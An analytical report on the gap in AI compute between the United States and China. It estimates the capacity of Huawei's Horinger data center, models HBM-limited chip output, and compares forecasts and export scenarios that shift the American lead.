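1. They measured the cooling equipment outside each building and on its roof to estimate how much heat it could remove. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so this shows how much power the servers can draw.
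2. They left out a group of buildings with too little cooling for AI chips. The other four could supply 286 megawatts to servers.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above cooling towers and colored blurs caused by moving fans. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
4. They estimated which chips Huawei had installed from its sales at the time, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale.

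The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that 76 percent of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. It projects that the fourth building will open in December 2026 and raise the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

Other evidence roughly supports the power estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators can supply 230 megawatts.

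Official figures for the wider Horinger district are also roughly consistent with the estimate for Huawei's campus. ABC Color reports that the district's data centers have a total of 146,000 petaFLOPS for AI, but it doesn't give the number format. If the figure is for 16-bit numbers, it equals about 148,000 H100s, and Huawei's campus would have a little over half of them. If it is for 8-bit numbers, it equals only 74,000 H100s, slightly less than the estimate for Huawei alone.

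Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee, is the largest in the world. The table compares it with Horinger, using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 times |
| Power for servers, in megawatts | 170 | 946 | 5.6 times |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 times |

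Horinger has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 but 18 percent of the power and cost. Each H100-equivalent cost about $79,000 at Horinger, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2. It also uses about 2.5 times as much electricity at Horinger. These costs are estimates too, but they suggest that weaker chips make a data center more expensive for the same amount of compute, even when its owner can get enough of them.

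Horinger is probably typical of the largest Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main data center regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, one of them also Huawei's. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and in August Horinger held about 11 percent of that number. Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take almost 1.5 million of them.

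Electricity seems to be a much smaller obstacle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI. The United States therefore has about 2.3 times as much data center capacity as China, but has received about seven times as much AI compute since 2022.

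## Forecasts of total compute in the two countries

Some analysts expect NVIDIA to produce a hundred times as much compute as Huawei in 2028, while others expect China to make all the AI chips it needs by then. Both forecasts could be right, because a country can meet its own demand with a small share of the world's compute. The biggest uncertainty is how many foreign chips Chinese companies can buy or rent, which depends on what the American and Chinese governments decide.

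### Extrapolating to parity

The simplest forecast extends each country's growth rate and calculates when the two lines cross. If the United States leads by a ratio R, the number of years until parity is:

T = ln R ÷ (ln C − ln A)

C and A are the factors by which the Chinese and American figures grow each year, so C is 1.24 if the Chinese figure grows 24 percent a year. If C is smaller than A, T is negative and China never catches up.

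Memory bandwidth shows how this works. At Blablová and Rahman's growth rates of 24 percent a year for Chinese chips and 13 percent for others, closing the 2.5-fold gap of July 2025 would take:

ln 2.5 ÷ (ln 1.24 − ln 1.13) = 9.9 years

Yet they wrote that parity could come as soon as the next generation of chips. At these rates the gap shrinks by only 9 percent a year, so it could close within two years only if it started at about 1.2 times. They may have relied on trend lines fitted to all chips. Those lines can be close together even when the two countries' best chips are far apart. Among the leading chips, American bandwidth has grown faster than Chinese bandwidth since 2019, so the formula gives no parity date.

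In the next generation, Rubin has a 5.5-fold lead over the Ascend 950DT, so with the same growth rates the formula puts parity 18 years away. Huawei's planned 960DT would cut that to nine. Because a single product launch can move the date by almost a decade, the formula is better for checking claims than for making predictions.

### Epoch AI's supply model

Epoch AI extends its memory-based estimate of Huawei's output through 2028. The baseline for this forecast counts only Chinese-made HBM:

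1. Wafers: CXMT goes from starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028, by SemiAnalysis's estimates. XMC adds a tenth as much.
2. Timing: the five-month delay between wafer and finished chip still applies.
3. Yield: only some of the wafers' memory ends up in working HBM stacks, and some of those stacks go into packages that fail.
4. Huawei's share: Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It gets all of XMC's.
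5. Compute per gigabyte: each Ascend needs a certain amount of memory and provides a certain number of H100-equivalents, so the gigabytes available determine the total compute.

The delay matters less in later years. If CXMT's wafer starts rise steadily between the year-end figures, chips finished in 2028 use an average of about 60,000 wafers a month, which is 60 percent of that year's year-end rate. In 2026, the average is only a quarter of the year-end rate.

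For NVIDIA, Epoch AI applies the same method to global HBM output, assuming that NVIDIA gets 52 percent of it in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028. The table shows NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in the median estimates.

| NVIDIA's lead in | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
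| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Total compute is the product of the two rows above it. Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and NVIDIA nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, NVIDIA's total is more than 20 times Huawei's.

China's memory shortage eases quickly in this forecast, but NVIDIA gets much more compute from each gigabyte of memory as it moves to Rubin Ultra. If the gap kept halving every two years after 2028, Huawei would reach parity in about 2041.

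The 2028 result depends heavily on how much memory NVIDIA puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for Rubin Ultra, but early reports gave a terabyte. At a terabyte each, NVIDIA could make only a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, and its lead would fall to roughly 25 times. Huawei could also make more chips by putting less memory in each, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

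### Memory from other sources

The baseline leaves out most of Huawei's current supply, including the cheaper memory in the 950PR. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep using such memory, but the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2026 includes a 960PR with only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. The 960PR may well use cheaper memory again. If Huawei made two million 960PRs in 2028, they would add about 2 million H100-equivalents and raise Huawei's output from 1 to 3 percent of NVIDIA's.

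HBM smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to bring Huawei's compute production close to NVIDIA's. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, it would still produce only 11 percent as much compute as NVIDIA. That much HBM would cost over $40 billion.

### How fast Chinese memory production is growing

China is expanding its production of ordinary memory faster than analysts expected. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would process 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Morgan Stanley now thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Nomura expects 350,000 at the end of 2026 and roughly 600,000 by about 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026).

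HBM is harder to make, and the evidence on it is mixed. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that in late October 2026 CXMT was preparing to produce HBM3E, the type used in NVIDIA's H200 and Blackwell chips, at yields of only 20 to 30 percent. South Korea's SK Hynix has a yield of about 70 percent, according to a Reuters report cited by the Russian business site CNews. Reuters' source said CXMT's version performs more like HBM3, the previous generation.

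Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Morgan Stanley, mass production of HBM began in November at yields of about 40 percent. The yield may have improved that quickly, since CXMT had also designed a version that was easier to make. But on November 25, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, still found no Chinese company producing HBM in volume. Huawei doesn't name the manufacturer of the HBM it sells under its own brand.

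If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 is probably too high. A smaller supply would matter to customers, since DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

Epoch AI made a rougher and deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030. It assumed that Chinese companies would process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be only 12 to 18 percent of NVIDIA's estimated output in 2028.

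The assumption of 2 million wafers is generous. The highest published estimate Epoch AI mentions is 1.4 million, which would reduce the result to about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's new roadmap changes the result less. It lists far more FP4 performance for the Ascend 980 than Epoch AI assumed, but its FP8 figure is slightly less than half the FP4 figure that Epoch AI assumed.

### Other forecasts of Huawei's output

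McGuire based his forecast on the number of chips instead of the memory supply. His median case has Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his high case doubles both figures. He assumed that NVIDIA would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027. The table gives Huawei's compute as a share of NVIDIA's.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
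| McGuire, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% | |
| McGuire, median case | | under 3% | 1% | |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | | under 4% | | |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | | 0.5% | | about 1% |

Huawei's share falls in McGuire's forecast even though its production doubles, because he assumed Huawei would sell only 950s in 2027 while NVIDIA moved on to Rubin. If half of the 4 million chips in the high case were 960DTs, which are now due in early 2027, Huawei's total would rise by half, to about 3 percent of NVIDIA's.

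Patel and colleagues saw much more potential in China's logic factories. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM. They estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and thought 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month.

Five million 910Cs would equal about 3.8 million H100s, or 17 percent of NVIDIA's estimated 2026 output. The memory shortage may therefore explain why Huawei produces 4 percent as much compute as NVIDIA rather than 17 percent, but even without the shortage, NVIDIA would produce six times as much as Huawei.

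SMIC is also expanding. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometers within about two years, and 500,000 by 2030. The number of usable chips will also depend heavily on yield. Goldman Sachs expects SMIC's yield on advanced chips to rise from 23 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2030, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*.

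### Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency

Several banks sound much more optimistic about China. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply 55 percent of the country's AI chips in 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023, and thinks weak demand could then replace short supply as the industry's main constraint. It forecasts Chinese supply of $91 billion and demand of $88 billion in 2028, according to Aigazine's *China AI chip market*. Morgan Stanley expects China to supply 76 percent of its own AI GPUs by 2030, according to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*.

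These forecasts compare Chinese supply with Chinese spending, so they are of little use for measuring the gap with the United States. Bernstein's forecast of $91 billion for all of 2028 is less than the $115.8 billion in revenue that NVIDIA reported for a single quarter in 2026.

Goldman Sachs is more cautious and expects China to make 410,000 advanced wafers a month in 2035, 34 percent less than the demand of 619,000. Its forecast seems to cover advanced chips of all kinds, while Morgan Stanley's covers only AI chips.

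JPMorgan forecasts the number of chips, which is easier to compare. It expects Chinese shipments to rise from around 1 million in 2025 to 5 million in 2028, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*. If the 5 million chips shipped in 2028 were all as powerful as the 960DT, they would provide about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for NVIDIA that year. If they were all as powerful as the Ascend 970, they would provide 9 percent.

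Five million chips seems achievable if we look only at recent sales. By IDC's count, companies other than NVIDIA sold 1.33 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, so the pace of sales would need to roughly double. But Chinese companies would need far more HBM than Epoch AI expects them to have, or would have to sell many chips without it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap will last, because export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. CXMT's move into HBM3E supports this view. The gap in chip performance has widened so far, but a few years of data aren't enough to test a claim about the long run.

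The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, including imported chips. It expects these shares to change little through 2027. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces stricter controls.

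### Export scenarios

Imports could raise China's total compute much faster than new factories could. McGuire considered a case in which NVIDIA sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. Their combined peak performance would be 3.4 times that of Huawei's estimated output for the year. McGuire thought that China could not make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, about nine times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger.

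IFP calculated how many times as much new compute the United States would get as China in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the formula is:

American advantage = (output of American chip designers × share staying in the US) ÷ Chinese output

In October 2025, IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and assumed that 75 percent would stay in the United States. It put Chinese production at 167,000 B300-equivalents, which would give the United States 31 times as much compute as China. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 12, because the smuggled chips would provide more compute than China's own production.

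In December 2025 IFP replaced its estimate of a 31-fold American advantage with a range of 21 to 49 times. The advantage would be 21 times if developers use Blackwell chips in FP8, and 49 times if they can make full use of FP4. Unlimited H200 exports would shrink it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on how many chips Chinese companies bought.

We can test the estimate without exports by using Epoch AI's figures for 2026. IFP assumed that NVIDIA accounts for 63 percent of American output and that other Chinese designers add half as much compute as Huawei. In millions of H100-equivalents, that gives:

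(23 ÷ 0.63 × 0.75) ÷ (0.88 × 1.5) = 21

The result matches the lower end of the range, as it should, because Epoch AI also uses FP8. But the match is partly luck, because IFP expected only about half as much compute from Huawei and less from NVIDIA, so the errors largely offset each other.

### How the assumptions held up in 2026

McGuire and IFP both misjudged the Chinese government. Beijing was already blocking NVIDIA's weaker H20, but McGuire called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected the restrictions to be brief or limited. Beijing then held back the H200 too. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval, while several Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*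 reports that NVIDIA then stopped shipping H200s.

Weaker American chips may fill some of the gap. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules. If compliance means each card has a total processing performance below 4,800, 3 million of them would provide at most 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

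Forecasts of Huawei's production were mostly too low. Mizuho Securities expected Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The table below compares several forecasts with later estimates.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, Ascends in 2025 | 700,000 | about 800,000 |
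| Patel and colleagues, Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | under 1 million | about 1.3 million |
| McGuire, Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | 1 million (median), 2 million (high) | about 1.5 million |
| AI Futures Project, American share of AI compute through 2027 | about 75% | 78% of new compute in early 2026 |

The 2026 figures are still estimates. Based on IDC's figure for the first half, Huawei would need to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year.

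Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later estimate. Their total was too low mainly because they thought cheaper memory, such as the 950PR's, was unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

### What a peak-performance trend leaves out

A trend line in peak performance follows only the best chip from each country. It leaves out:

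- the number of chips that each company makes
- other chip designers
- chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle in or rent abroad
- memory
- utilization

The next table shows how much each of these could change the American lead in 2026. The first three rows build up to the 21-fold lead calculated above. Each later row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| What the comparison covers | American lead |
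|---|---|
| One B300 and one Ascend 950, in FP8 | 4.5 times |
| NVIDIA's and Huawei's total output | 26 times |
| All designers, with 75% of American chips staying in the US | 21 times |
| The same, measured by memory bandwidth | 13–16 times |
| The same, adjusted for DeepSeek's inference results | 10–14 times |
| The same, if the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered China | 14 times |
| The same, if smugglers diverted 4% of American chips | 10 times |
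| The same, with the rented chips implied by Jefferies' forecast | 6–7 times |
| The same, with McGuire's 3 million H200s | 6 times |

The number of chips has the largest effect, raising the American lead from 4.5 times to 26 times. Imported and rented chips have the next largest effect and could cut the 21-fold lead by more than two-thirds. Memory and utilization reduce it by half at most. These two adjustments overlap, because Huawei's chips do relatively well at inference partly due to their memory bandwidth. For training, lower utilization of Chinese chips would probably increase the American lead.

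The row on rented chips is based on a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jefferies thinks the American rule on remote access could cost NVIDIA $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue in 2027. At $40,000 per B300, that much money would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or about three to four times what Huawei produces in 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the revenue comes from networking and other equipment. NVIDIA expects to sell the chips to other customers, so the rule could reduce the compute available to Chinese companies without reducing the world's total.
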